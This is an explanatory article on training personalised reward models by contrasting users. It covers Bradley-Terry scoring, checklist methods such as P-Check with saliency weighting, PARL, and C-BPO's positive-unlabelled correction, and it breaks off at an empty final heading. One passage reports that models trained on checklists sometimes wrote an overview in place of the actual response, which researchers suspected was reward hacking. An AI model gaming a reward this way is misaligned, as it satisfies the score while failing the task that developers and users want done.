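# Contrastive training across users for personalised reward models

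## What does a personalised reward model have to learn?

A personalised reward model scores a language model's responses by how well they suit one particular person. An ordinary reward model gives each response to a query a single score, regardless of who is asking. Developers use this score either to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model to write responses that score higher. The second use is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting a chatbot to what people like. Some methods, most of them from 2025 and 2026, train personalised reward models by contrasting one user with others, using what other people prefer or write to bring out what is distinctive in that user's taste.

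### From choices to scores

Those data are preference pairs. A user sees two responses to one query, chooses one and rejects the other. To get from choices to scores, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use it in this form:

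$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Suppose that one response has a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the user should choose the first response with probability 0.73. A difference of 3 would make that 0.95, and no difference at all makes it 0.5. (Adding ten to both scores changes nothing.)

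Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for a pair, also given in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the user's choice. With scores of 2 for the first response and 1 for the second, the penalty is 0.31 if the user chose the first and 1.31 if they chose the second.

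Two users, Ana and Ben, both ask how to start running. Response A is an eight-week timetable and response B is a friendly pep talk. Ana chooses A and Ben chooses B. If the model scores the responses the same way for both users, and $d$ is the score of A minus the score of B, the total penalty for the two choices is $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$. This is smallest at $d = 0$, where the penalty is 1.39 and the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5. Any other value of $d$ predicts only one of the two choices correctly. If the model instead scores the responses separately for each user, with a gap of +3 for Ana and −3 for Ben, the total penalty drops to 0.10.

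More data of the same kind does not help. If 70 out of 100 users side with Ana, the best shared gap is about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance of choosing A, and the model wrongly predicts the choice of each of the other 30. Standard RLHF has this problem because it pools everyone's comparisons and fits one score to all of them.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared a single set of scores for all users with scores fitted to each user. Sixty simulated users judged a common pool of responses, and some users made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct response pairs. The single set of scores predicted 52% of the held-out choices, barely better than guessing, while the scores fitted to each user predicted 91%.

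Real disagreement can be much milder. Dong and colleagues looked at five people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. At least one of the five disagreed with the others on 49% of the items, yet the majority vote still matched each person's choices 81 to 87% of the time. A shared score can therefore predict most choices on data like that. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between the accuracy of such a shared model and the individual's consistency, since nobody can predict a person's choices more reliably than that person repeats them.

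### Letting the score depend on the user

A personalised reward model therefore needs a description of the user as an extra input, and the main families of models differ in the description they use.

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents each user as a vector, a short list of numbers called a user embedding. An encoder compresses some of the user's past preference pairs into this embedding, and a decoder uses it to score a new response. The numbers have no preset meaning, and the model learns whatever encoding helps it predict choices.

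Other methods build the user's score as a weighted mix of a few scores that all users share:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j} w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the query, $y$ the response, $\phi_j$ the $j$-th shared score and $w_{u,j}$ the weight that user $u$ puts on it. One shared score might track detail and another warmth, though the learned scores have no labels. Personalising for a new user means finding a few weights. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, estimates them from the user's answers to 10 to 20 questions, choosing each question to resolve what is most uncertain about the weights so far. In a test with real users, its responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time.

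LoRe (Low-Rank Reward Modeling, from Bose and colleagues in 2025) has the same structure, but it requires weights that are zero or positive and sum to one. With a single shared score and no negative weights, every user, including Ana and Ben, must rank A and B the same way. In the artificial population of Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe with one shared score got 51% of choices right, while a variant that allows negative weights got 89%. LoRe needed a second shared score to reach similar accuracy.

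Many experiments use two related methods as baselines. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a small network to predict new choices from embeddings of earlier ones, and PAL (Pluralistic Alignment) gives each user a set of weights over a few prototype preferences.

A description of the user can also be plain text. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, give a written persona to a judge, meaning a language model that receives a query with two responses and picks the better one. To write the persona, a language model first guesses, for each of the user's past pairs, which response the user chose and why. The method throws away the explanations behind wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times, keeps the batch of explanations that best predicts some other pairs from the same user, and has the language model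 turn that batch into a persona. Finally it adds a few of the user's past choices as worked examples. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the Llama 3.1 model as judge, accuracy on conversations from the website Chatbot Arena went from 53.7% without any information about the user to 61.6%. (Accuracy means the share of held-out pairs in which the model favours the response that the user chose. The margin of error was about four points either way.)

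These methods may pick up less individual taste than they seem to, at least in one careful test. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a part shared across the population and a personal remainder, then fitted the model to two large sets of real preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, deleting the personal remainder changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On both datasets, a direction fitted to another user chosen at random predicted a person's choices about as well as their own did. The method can detect individual preferences in some cases. When Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial preferences in the PRISM data, it found them, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real individual preferences may be weaker than the planted ones, or they may take a form that this kind of model does not capture.

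The same team found that LoRe's published accuracies were too high. The released code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by punctuation alone. With the formatting fixed, LoRe's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model it was built on.

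### Bad, or just not to their taste?

All these methods start from the same choices, and the reasons for those choices are ambiguous. Suppose a user asks how to get limescale out of a kettle. She chooses a three-line response that recommends vinegar and rejects four cheerful paragraphs that recommend bleach. She may have rejected the second response because bleach in a kettle is unsafe, because the response was long, or because its cheerfulness annoyed her. The Bradley-Terry formula requires only that the rejected response get the lower score, whatever the reason. A model can therefore satisfy it by learning "no bleach", without learning anything about this user in particular.

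Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. A large user history might solve it, since the quirks of individual pairs would average out, but in their setting a user often supplies only 5 to 15 pairs. Seo and Lee (2026) describe the problem similarly in *P-CHECK*, where a model writes a checklist of criteria for each query. They say that preference pairs "mix objective errors with subjective dislikes", so a checklist that a language model derives from them may look personal but test for general quality.

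In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well a reward model can do by judging general quality alone. They started with real users' questions, each with a list of that user's criteria for an answer. Google's Gemini-3-Flash then wrote two responses to each question. They gave it the criteria for the chosen response and told it to avoid them for the rejected one. This produced 2,830 pairs of responses on art and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture.

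If the two responses differed only in how well they suited one person, a reward model with no information about that person should score about 50%. Without the user's profile, most of the models that Ma, Gao and colleagues tested scored between 60 and 70%, and the best reached 70 to 75%, with a peak of 75.94%. When Gemini-3-Flash judged the responses using the user's true criteria, it scored between 97.8 and 99.1%, depending on the subject.

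*Personalized RewardBench* attributes this to overlap between personal and general preferences. Each criterion comes from one user's stated needs, but many describe things that nearly everyone likes, such as a clear structure or practical advice. In one example, a user has a problem at work, and one criterion is communication with the supervisor. A reward model trained on average taste will favour the response that suggests a frank, well-prepared conversation, because that is sensible professional advice for anyone. It therefore ranks the pair correctly without any information about the user. On this reading, the remaining gap of more than 20 points reflects preferences specific to the user.

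The overlap is surely real, but the size of that gap is less certain. The rejected responses were also somewhat worse in general. Human raters gave them 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen ones, and there were smaller differences in factual accuracy. So some of the 70 to 75% may reflect general quality, which the benchmark was meant to hold constant. Style also differs slightly between chosen and rejected responses. A simple classifier that uses only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" picked the chosen response 61 to 65% of the time, although it had trained on pairs from the benchmark and the reward models had not. Paraphrasing every response changed the accuracy of six reward models by about two points at most, so they do not seem to rely on wording. The near-perfect score comes from the same model that wrote the responses, using the same criteria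 it wrote them to, so a high score is to be expected.

When Ma, Gao and colleagues gave the reward models on this benchmark the user's raw history, accuracy fell. When they first trained a separate model to infer the user's criteria for the current question from that history, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without any history. The history therefore contains useful information, but a model has to learn to extract the part that matters for the current question.

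### Other people as a contrast

Methods that train across users try to resolve the ambiguity by adding comparisons in which quality should not determine which response is preferred. The target user is the person whose preferences the model is to learn. A contrast user is another person whose preferences or texts the method compares with the target user's. A contrast example is a response written by a contrast user, or generated for one by a language model, that training treats as a negative example for the target user.

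In the kettle case, the contrast user might enjoy long, chatty explanations. A response for him might recommend vinegar in four cheerful paragraphs. The target user's three-line response is no more correct than his. The two differ in length and tone, so a model that learns to tell them apart has to learn something about her taste.

This can go wrong in two ways. First, nobody asked the target user about the chatty vinegar response, and she might have liked it, which would make it a false negative. Second, both users want advice that works, so a model that learns to mark down everything in the contrast example will mark down the vinegar along with the chattiness. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls what users share "preference overlap", which includes both the basic demands of a task and the tastes of a whole community. This overlap does harm here,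 although it also lifts reward models above 50% on Personalized RewardBench.

### The datasets

Experiments on these methods draw on a small number of datasets, and they come in two kinds: records of choices and records of writing.

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench (not to be confused with Personalized RewardBench) by cutting two datasets down to personalised versions. For PRISM, about 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to various language models, often about values and controversial subjects, and rated the responses. PRISM-Personalized has 723 users with a median of 22 preference pairs each. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The version used here has 33,000 conversations, and Chatbot Arena-Personalized has 131 users with a median of 7 preference pairs each.

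The datasets include only users with at least five pairs and only queries that a language model rated as open to personalisation. They also exclude every pair on which five language-model judges largely agreed. This last filter removes many pairs in which one response is plainly bad, which helps explain why a judge without user information scores only a little above 50% on these sets. It also favours pairs that are close to a tie, where a user's choice may be partly noise.

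Even so, the filter does not isolate individual taste. *P-GenRM* (2026), which presents a newer judge that infers a persona, reports results for a "Finetuned Reward Model". Ryan and colleagues use that name for a model trained on everyone's pairs with no personalisation. The model reaches 67.2% on Chatbot Arena-Personalized and 63.3% on PRISM-Personalized, against 56.4% and 52.0% for an untrained judge of the same size. If *P-GenRM* uses the name in the same way, learning what this crowd of users likes on the whole would account for a gain of about eleven points on each personalised test. Higher accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence of personalisation until one knows how an unpersonalised model does after the same training.

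BESPOKE, from 2025, tests personalisation in language models that search for information before they respond. It has reference answers from human annotators but no training data, so Seo and Lee use it to test whether a reward model trained on PRISM still works on a different dataset.

For each user, LaMP and LongLaMP contain past texts, a new task and the text the user actually wrote for it. The LaMP tasks used here are news headlines and titles of scholarly papers. The LongLaMP tasks, as *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) describes them, are paper abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Ma, Zhao and colleagues score a model's attempt with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences it shares with the user's own text. ROUGE rewards the right content as well as the right style, so here too a better score does not necessarily mean that the model understands the user better.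 Neither dataset contains rejected responses, so a method that needs negative examples has to generate them or take them from other users.

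## How are contrast examples from other users built and used?

P-Check, which Seo and Lee published at the ACL conference in July 2026, trains on PRISM, a dataset that includes real rejected responses. It adds more negative examples because a single rejected response rarely shows whether the user disliked its content or its style. A language model writes the extra examples, each to suit someone other than the target user.

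P-Check trains a checklist generator, a small language model that writes a checklist for one user and one query. A separate judge scores each response on every criterion in the checklist. Contrast users only affect how important each criterion looks in the training data, and the system does not use them after training.

### Finding the criteria

GPT-4o-mini first writes a user summary from each user's history. It is prompted to work out from the past pairs what made each chosen response better for this person, and to describe the user's tastes in content, style, tone and structure. The prompt also forbids remarks that would fit almost anyone, such as "user prefers clear answers". One published summary describes a user who likes concrete facts and historical context, in a concise and organised form such as bullet points.

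GPT-4o-mini then receives this summary, a new query and a pair of responses to that query, labelled to show which one the user chose. It writes several criteria that the chosen response meets and the rejected one fails. The woman in the kettle example chose three lines about vinegar over four cheerful paragraphs about bleach. The criteria might be "recommends something safe to use in a kettle", "takes only a few lines" and "leaves out the cheerful chat".

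The finished checklist must not mention either response and must read as if it followed from the summary and the query alone, because the checklist generator will have only these two inputs when it is in use. Beside each criterion, GPT-4o-mini notes the evidence for it in the summary or the query. The generator writes the checklist before the judge looks at any response, so the same criteria apply to every response to that query.

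SynthesizeMe, the persona method of Ryan and colleagues, is stricter at this stage because its language model has to predict the user's choice. P-Check gives the model the choice from the start, and a language model given the answer can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice, including a careless one.

Seo and Lee filter the checklists with a judge (Llama 3.1 8B), which scores both responses using the summary and the new checklist. The checklist enters the training data only if the chosen response scores higher. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini generates another. This removes checklists that a judge cannot apply, but not generic ones, since a checklist that contained only "no bleach" would pass.

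The surviving checklists still mix the user's taste with general quality, and they contain trivial items alongside the ones that mattered to the user. P-Check keeps all these criteria and uses contrast examples from other users to try to work out how much each one should count.

### Writing responses for other people

For each query, P-Check picks three contrast users whose summaries lie far from the target user's. A language model receives one contrast user's summary and the target user's query, and writes a response to suit the contrast user. Some responses come from GPT-4o and others from a Qwen3 model, so that the negative examples do not all have one model's style. The negative pool contains these responses and the one that the target user actually rejected.

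In the kettle example, the chatty vinegar response for the contrast user meets the safety criterion but fails the length and chat criteria. The bleach response failed all three, so it could not be used to distinguish between them. With both responses in the pool, length and chat separate the chosen response from every negative example, while safety separates it only from the bleach response.

Contrast examples work best when they are good responses for another user. For Personalized RewardBench, Ma, Gao and colleagues produced negative examples by having a model avoid the user's criteria, and these responses were somewhat worse in general. A response written to please another user need not be worse. In principle, it should do well on whatever both users want and badly only where their tastes differ, though a language model working from a vague summary may just write something bland.

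No one, including the contrast user, has judged these responses. They reflect that user's preferences only through a summary that one language model wrote and another tried to follow.

For this reason Seo and Lee do not derive new criteria from the contrast examples. If they did, and the friendly vinegar response also contained a short history of the electric kettle, a language model comparing it with the chosen response might add the criterion "contains no historical background". But the woman has never rejected historical background, and she might have enjoyed it. In that case the contrast example is a false negative and the new criterion is wrong.

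A false negative can do less damage when the list of criteria is fixed, because every criterion on the list fits a choice the woman made. It can still shift weight towards the wrong criterion, such as brevity when she cared only about the bleach. A fixed list also prevents contrast users from revealing a taste that the labelled pair does not show. If both original responses had been three lines long, the list would have no criterion about length, and no number of long-winded contrast examples would add one.

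*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives negative examples more influence. Its method, PARL, works with texts that users wrote themselves. A language model proposes criteria from part of a user's history, and PARL drops any criterion that too few of those texts meet (at the strictest setting, every text must meet it). PARL then compares another text by the same user with attempts by personalised language models to write that text. These negative examples imitate the target user, whereas P-Check's are responses for other people.

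PARL uses the comparison to train the model that proposes the criteria, by reinforcement learning: the model tries out criteria and learns to favour the kind that earn a high reward. The central quantity in that reward is

$$\Gamma = \prod_{y'} \sigma\big(\kappa\,[S(y) - S(y')]\big)$$

Here $S(y)$ is the average score of the user's own text across the criteria, $S(y')$ is the same average for one of the imitations, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model, and $\kappa$ is a constant that makes the result more sensitive to the difference between the two scores. An imitation that scores as well as the user's text contributes a factor of 0.5, and one that scores far worse contributes a factor near 1. Because the factors are multiplied, the criteria earn a high reward only if they score the user's text well above every imitation.

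So in PARL the negative examples do shape which criteria the model learns to write, although no user rejected them either. PARL assumes that a user's own text suits that user better than an imitation does, which is a fairly safe assumption. But language models wrote all the negative examples, so the model could learn criteria that detect machine writing in general. The check against the user's other texts would not catch such criteria, because a person wrote all of those texts too.

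### Measuring saliency

P-Check calculates each criterion's weight from its saliency, which measures how much the criterion helps separate the chosen response from the negative pool. Llama 3.1 8B scores every response on every criterion from 1 to 10, with a brief explanation before each score. A 10 means the response fully and explicitly meets the criterion, and a 1 means it does not meet it at all.

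Let $P$ be the chosen response's total score over the whole checklist, and let $N$ be the average total of the responses in the negative pool. The ratio $N/P$ shows how close the negative examples come to the chosen response. Now remove criterion $k$ and write the new totals as $P_{-k}$ and $N_{-k}$. The saliency of the criterion is

$$\text{saliency}(k) = \frac{N_{-k}}{P_{-k}} - \frac{N}{P}$$

Seo and Lee also add a very small constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A criterion's saliency is positive if removing it narrows the gap between the chosen response and the negative examples, and negative if removing it widens the gap. P-Check sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that the weights of a checklist sum to one. The calculation takes little compute because removing a criterion only means leaving its score out of the sum, so the model does not have to score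 anything again.

Here is an invented example with three criteria, one rejected response and one contrast example.

| | A: personal style | B: accuracy | C: completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Rejected response | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Contrast example | 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| Average of the two negatives | 3.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 14 |

With all three criteria, the ratio is 14/27, or about 0.519. Removing each criterion in turn gives:

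- A: 10.5/18 − 14/27 ≈ 0.583 − 0.519 ≈ 0.065
- B: 10/18 − 14/27 ≈ 0.556 − 0.519 ≈ 0.037
- C: 7.5/18 − 14/27 ≈ 0.417 − 0.519 ≈ −0.102

The value for C becomes zero. A and B sum to about 0.102, so the weights are 0.64 for personal style, 0.36 for accuracy and 0 for completeness.

With only the rejected response in the pool, accuracy would get all the weight, because accuracy was that response's worst failing. The contrast example is fairly accurate and nearly complete but has the wrong style, so adding it moves most of the weight to style. The method is designed to do this, but the whole weight of 0.64 comes from a response the user never saw. If she would have liked its style, the weight is wrong, and nothing in the calculation would show the mistake.

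Completeness gets no weight, even though the chosen response beats the negative examples on it by 9 to an average of 6.5, because saliency is relative to the rest of the checklist. The negative examples reach 72% of the chosen response's score on completeness but 52% on the checklist as a whole, so including completeness makes them look closer to the chosen response. It follows algebraically that any criterion has positive saliency only if the negative examples reach a lower percentage of the chosen response's score on it than they do overall.

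The overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for the individual criteria, so they cannot all be below it. Every checklist therefore has at least one criterion with zero weight, even if all its criteria are excellent. Similarly, one criterion in a thoroughly generic checklist will normally have the highest weight. Because saliency ranks criteria within a single checklist, a high weight does not prove that a criterion is personal.

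Other methods ask a language model for the weights. *P-GenRM* prompts the model for a list of criteria based on the user's past choices, with a percentage weight for each. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate the importance of each checklist item from 0 to 100. Their checklists depend only on the instruction, so they are the same for all users. P-Check bases its weights on how real responses and contrast examples score, which has the advantage that anyone can trace a weight back to those scores.

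Those scores are noisy, though. Seo and Lee run the scoring model with some randomness (a temperature of 1.0), so the same response might get a 6 for accuracy on one run and a 7 on the next. In the invented example, one extra point for the contrast example's accuracy changes the weights from 0.64 and 0.36 to 0.80 and 0.20.

### From weights to a reward

P-Check gives the checklist generator three labels, Essential, Important and Optional, in place of these exact weights. A language model can learn to write these labels like any other words.

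To assign the labels, P-Check sorts the criteria from highest to lowest weight and adds up the weights in that order. Criteria within the first 40% of the total weight are Essential, those between 40% and 90% are Important, and the rest are Optional. Seo and Lee do not specify how to label a criterion that crosses a threshold, as personal style does in the invented example, where it covers 0 to 64%. If the label depends on where a criterion starts, style is Essential, accuracy is Important and completeness is Optional. If it depends on where the criterion ends, style is Important, the other two are Optional, and nothing is Essential. The first rule seems more likely, since it gives every checklist at least one Essential criterion.

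On that reading, some of the noise in the scores does not affect the labels. For example, style and accuracy would get the same labels with weights of 0.80 and 0.20 as with 0.64 and 0.36.

The checklist generator is a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. For each training example, it receives a user summary and a query and learns to reproduce the checklist, complete with evidence, criteria and labels. Training minimises

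$$-\sum \log p(\text{labelled checklist} \mid \text{summary}, \text{query})$$

where the sum runs over all the training examples. This is the ordinary way to train a language model, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There is nothing contrastive about it. The generator never sees a contrast example, and everything that the other users contribute has to pass through the choice of one of three labels beside each criterion. This keeps the method simple to use, because a new user needs only a history. It also limits how much the contrast can teach the model.

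When the system is in use, the generator writes a checklist and the judge scores a response on each criterion from 1 to 10. The judge is an ordinary language model without any special training. The reward is a weighted sum of its scores:

$$r = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important criteria and 0.3 for Optional criteria. A longer checklist gives higher totals, but this does not matter when the judge uses the same checklist for every response to a query.

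Seo and Lee chose these three numbers by trying twelve combinations on PRISM and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. Test accuracy ranged from 61.1% to 65.2% across the twelve, which is not negligible, although they describe accuracy as not very sensitive to the choice. The conversion also loses some of what saliency measured. In the invented example, completeness had a weight of zero, but as an Optional criterion it counts for 0.3. Rescaled to sum to one, the three criteria's weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15.

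One of Seo and Lee's published cases shows the whole calculation. The user who likes concrete facts and historical context asked for something interesting about the band Guns N' Roses. The generator wrote six criteria. Specific information and historical significance were Essential. A range of topics, a clear structure and encouragement to explore further were Important, and an authoritative tone was Optional. The user had chosen a bulleted overview of the band's career over a short response about the song "November Rain". The overview scored 8 and 6 on the Essential criteria, 8, 9 and 2 on the Important ones and 9 on the Optional one, for a reward of

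$$1.0 \times 14 + 0.7 \times 19 + 0.3 \times 9 = 30.0$$

The response about the song got 13.1, so the judge correctly preferred the overview.

Seo and Lee acknowledge that they picked this case because it went well. The labels did not change the outcome, since the overview also wins if all six criteria count equally (42 to 21). Several of the criteria would suit almost any fan who asked the question. None of them measures factual accuracy. The overview got 8 out of 10 for specific information even though it says the band formed in 1987 instead of 1985.

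A checklist can also miss what makes a response useful at all. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that models trained to satisfy checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. They suspected reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Their checklists were not personalised, but P-Check's reward has a similar form, and developers can also use it to train models.

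### Can a model work out the right criteria?

The generator receives only a summary and a query, so P-Check depends on these being enough to infer what a user cares about. Seo and Lee examined this in a preliminary study with 100 users from PRISM-Personalized.

For each case, GPT-4o wrote two checklists, one to justify the response the user chose and one to justify the response they rejected. Human reviewers checked that both checklists had a plausible basis in the user's history and that each supported its response, and they corrected or replaced any that failed. Seo and Lee then gave language models the history, the query and both checklists, and asked which checklist explained the user's judgement. The models did about as well as chance.

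Seo and Lee conclude that language models struggle to infer a user's criteria. This may be true, but the test would be hard for anyone, because the reviewers had made sure that both checklists fitted the user's history. If someone's past choices support a good case for either response, the history may not contain the answer, in which case a better model would not find it either. P-Check would then have the same problem, because its generator works from a summary of the same history.

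The other half of the study tested whether the right checklist helps judges. Seo and Lee used cases with at least four preference pairs from the same user for the same query. They derived the checklist from some of those pairs and tested judges on the others. With the checklist, judges picked the user's preferred response much more often. A persona based on the same user's history and labelled pairs helped only slightly.

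This is better evidence, because the judge had to apply the criteria to new pairs, though it is less clear how new they were. PRISM users rated several responses at a time, and Ryan and colleagues turned each set of ratings into all the pairs it allowed, so two pairs can share a response. Seo and Lee call their pairs "non-overlapping". If this means only that no pair appears twice, a checklist that justifies a user's favourite response in one pair may help the judge recognise the same response in another. Shared responses would help the persona less, since it describes the user in general and not what the user wanted from a particular query.

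The study therefore supports the idea of a checklist for each query more than it shows that a model can write the right one. Seo and Lee also tested checklists written by various models, using cases from the preliminary study. GPT-5 rated how closely these matched the checklists that justified the users' choices. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters scored 2.70 without P-Check's training and 3.81 with it, while GPT-4o-mini scored 3.54. The small model clearly learns something from the training, but part of the gain may come from learning the usual form of such checklists, because GPT-4o wrote the reference checklists for much the same purpose as GPT-4o-mini wrote the training ones.

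The generator can also rely too much on what a user usually likes. In one example of failure chosen by Seo and Lee, a user who liked direct, factual responses asked whether animals go to heaven or hell. The user preferred a response that animals "go to a happy place" to a neutral statement that beliefs about the afterlife vary. But the generator had made scientific consensus and empirical evidence Essential criteria, so the neutral statement won by 20.1 to 8.5. Better weights would not have made the preferred response win, because the neutral statement scored at least as high on every criterion. Seo and Lee suggest that a model with 3 billion parameters may be too small to detect when a user's habits do not apply to a question.

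Even a perfect generator could use only preferences that someone can put into words. Seo and Lee acknowledge that tone, style, pacing and the "feel" of a response are hard to state as rules, and that a checklist may capture them only in part. For example, a person can recognise that a joke isn't funny without being able to say why. The user embeddings in VPL are not limited to preferences that can be put into words, but nobody can read them to find out which preferences they encode.

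## What other ways are there to learn from differences between users?

In P-Check, a language model writes every contrast example, and the contrast users affect only the weights of existing criteria. C-BPO, which Ma, Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, trains directly on texts that other people wrote. It also trains the generator, the language model that writes the responses, instead of producing a reward model as P-Check does.

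### Other people's texts as negative examples

Suppose Ana and Ben both review films online. Ana writes three dry sentences about the plot and the acting, while Ben discusses them in several paragraphs full of exclamation marks. The usual way to make a model write like Ana is to fine-tune it on her past reviews, adjusting it to make those reviews more probable. Developers normally leave the shared model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each user. The model picks up Ana's habits, but the training doesn't separate the habits particular to her from those of film reviewers in general.

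Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard way to train a generator by contrast, raises the probability of the chosen response in a preference pair relative to the rejected one. DPO needs two responses to the same query, but Ana's history has only one review of each film. C-BPO therefore builds on methods that need only single texts, each labelled thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It treats all of Ana's reviews as thumbs-up and other people's reviews, whatever the film, as thumbs-down.

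There is no separate reward model. The generator's own probabilities supply an implicit reward, as they do in DPO:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to text $y$ for task $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. A text has a positive reward if training has made it more probable and a negative one if less probable. A stock phrase gets no reward just for being probable under every model. In principle this ratio could score any response for Ana, so C-BPO learns a kind of personalised reward, but Ma, Zhao and colleagues use that reward only to train the generator.

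Each text then has one of two losses:

$$\ell^{+} = -\log\sigma(r - \delta), \qquad \ell^{-} = -\log\sigma(-(r - \delta))$$

The loss on Ana's texts is $\ell^{+}$, which is small when their reward is well above the reference point $\delta$, and the loss on other people's texts is $\ell^{-}$, which is small when their reward is well below it. Both losses come from Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which sets $\delta$ halfway between the average reward of the good texts and that of the bad ones. KTO, an earlier method, computes $\delta$ from the average reward of the other responses in the same training batch, with a minimum of zero. C-BPO uses BCO's midpoint but keeps a separate running average for each group, so that $\delta$ does not drift when one group has far more texts than the other.

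Preference overlap is a problem because a negative label also penalises what users have in common. Ana's and Ben's reviews both name the film, say something about the acting and end with a verdict. Marking a whole review by Ben as negative makes all of this less likely, along with his exclamation marks. In the experiments of Ma, Zhao and colleagues, plain BCO and KTO with other users' texts as negatives scored lower on all five tasks than fine-tuning on the user's own texts alone, as measured by ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words.

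### Correcting for what users share

C-BPO takes its correction from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of statistics for data in which some cases are known positives and the rest have no label. For example, a clinic might have a list of patients with a confirmed disease and the records of everyone else, most of whom were never tested. Some of those people also have the disease, so a classifier that treats them all as healthy will learn to disregard some real symptoms. But if the clinic knows what share of the untested patients are ill, it can correct the average error without knowing which ones are.

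In C-BPO, Ana's texts are the known positives and other people's texts are the unlabelled cases. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the unlabelled cases that are really positive. Let $L^{-}_{\text{others}}$ be the average of $\ell^{-}$ over other people's texts, $L^{-}_{\text{own}}$ its average over Ana's own texts, and $L^{-}_{\text{true}}$ its average over the true negatives, which nobody can observe directly. Since the unlabelled cases are a mixture,

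$$L^{-}_{\text{others}} = \alpha\, L^{-}_{\text{own}} + (1-\alpha)\, L^{-}_{\text{true}}$$

and therefore

$$L^{-}_{\text{true}} = \frac{L^{-}_{\text{others}} - \alpha\, L^{-}_{\text{own}}}{1-\alpha}$$

Everything on the right can be computed, given a value for $\alpha$. C-BPO adds this estimate to the ordinary loss on Ana's texts:

$$L = L^{+}_{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\{0,\; L^{-}_{\text{others}} - \alpha\, L^{-}_{\text{own}}\}$$

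Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the loss is 0.8 on other people's texts treated as negatives and 1.2 on Ana's own texts treated as negatives. The correction subtracts 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 from 0.8, which leaves 0.44, then divides by 0.7 to give about 0.63. The result is lower than 0.8 because the model already rates Ana's texts highly, so other people's texts that resemble hers add an unusually large loss, which the correction removes.

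C-BPO uses the $\max$ to replace negative estimates with zero, because a true average loss cannot be negative. If the loss on other people's texts fell to 0.3 and the rest stayed the same, the difference would be 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06, and C-BPO would use zero. Without the $\max$, a flexible model could overfit by driving this term further below zero to keep lowering its total loss.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is again 0.3, that training starts from the reference model and, for simplicity, that all texts in a group have the same reward. At the start every reward is zero and every loss is 0.69, so the corrected term is also 0.69 and the correction changes nothing. Once Ana's texts are 0.5 above $\delta$ and everyone else's are 0.5 below it, the plain loss on the other texts is 0.47 and the corrected one is 0.26. When the two groups are each 1 away from $\delta$, the corrected term would be negative,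 so C-BPO sets it to zero and the other people's texts stop having any influence. Plain BCO would go on making those texts less probable, so much of the correction's effect is to stop this earlier.

It also has an effect before that point, because the minus sign in front of $L^{-}_{\text{own}}$ means training can lower the total by making Ana's own texts even more probable. Those texts contain the film's name, the remark about the acting and the verdict, so this counteracts the damage that the thumbs-down on Ben's reviews does to the same features. Ma, Zhao and colleagues say this is why the method works.

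Ma, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the derivation. Some of the untested patients in the clinic are ill, but none of Ben's reviews is one of Ana's, so the other people's texts are not a mixture in the required sense. They answer that each text is itself a mixture of a general part that everyone shares and an individual part. That is plausible, but the algebra uses only averages over whole texts and does not identify which parts of a text are shared. It proves the correction for a mixture of texts, and the extension to a mixture of features is only an analogy. They accordingly call $\alpha$ an "empirical correction coefficient" here, and no longer treat it as a true proportion.

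### Estimating alpha

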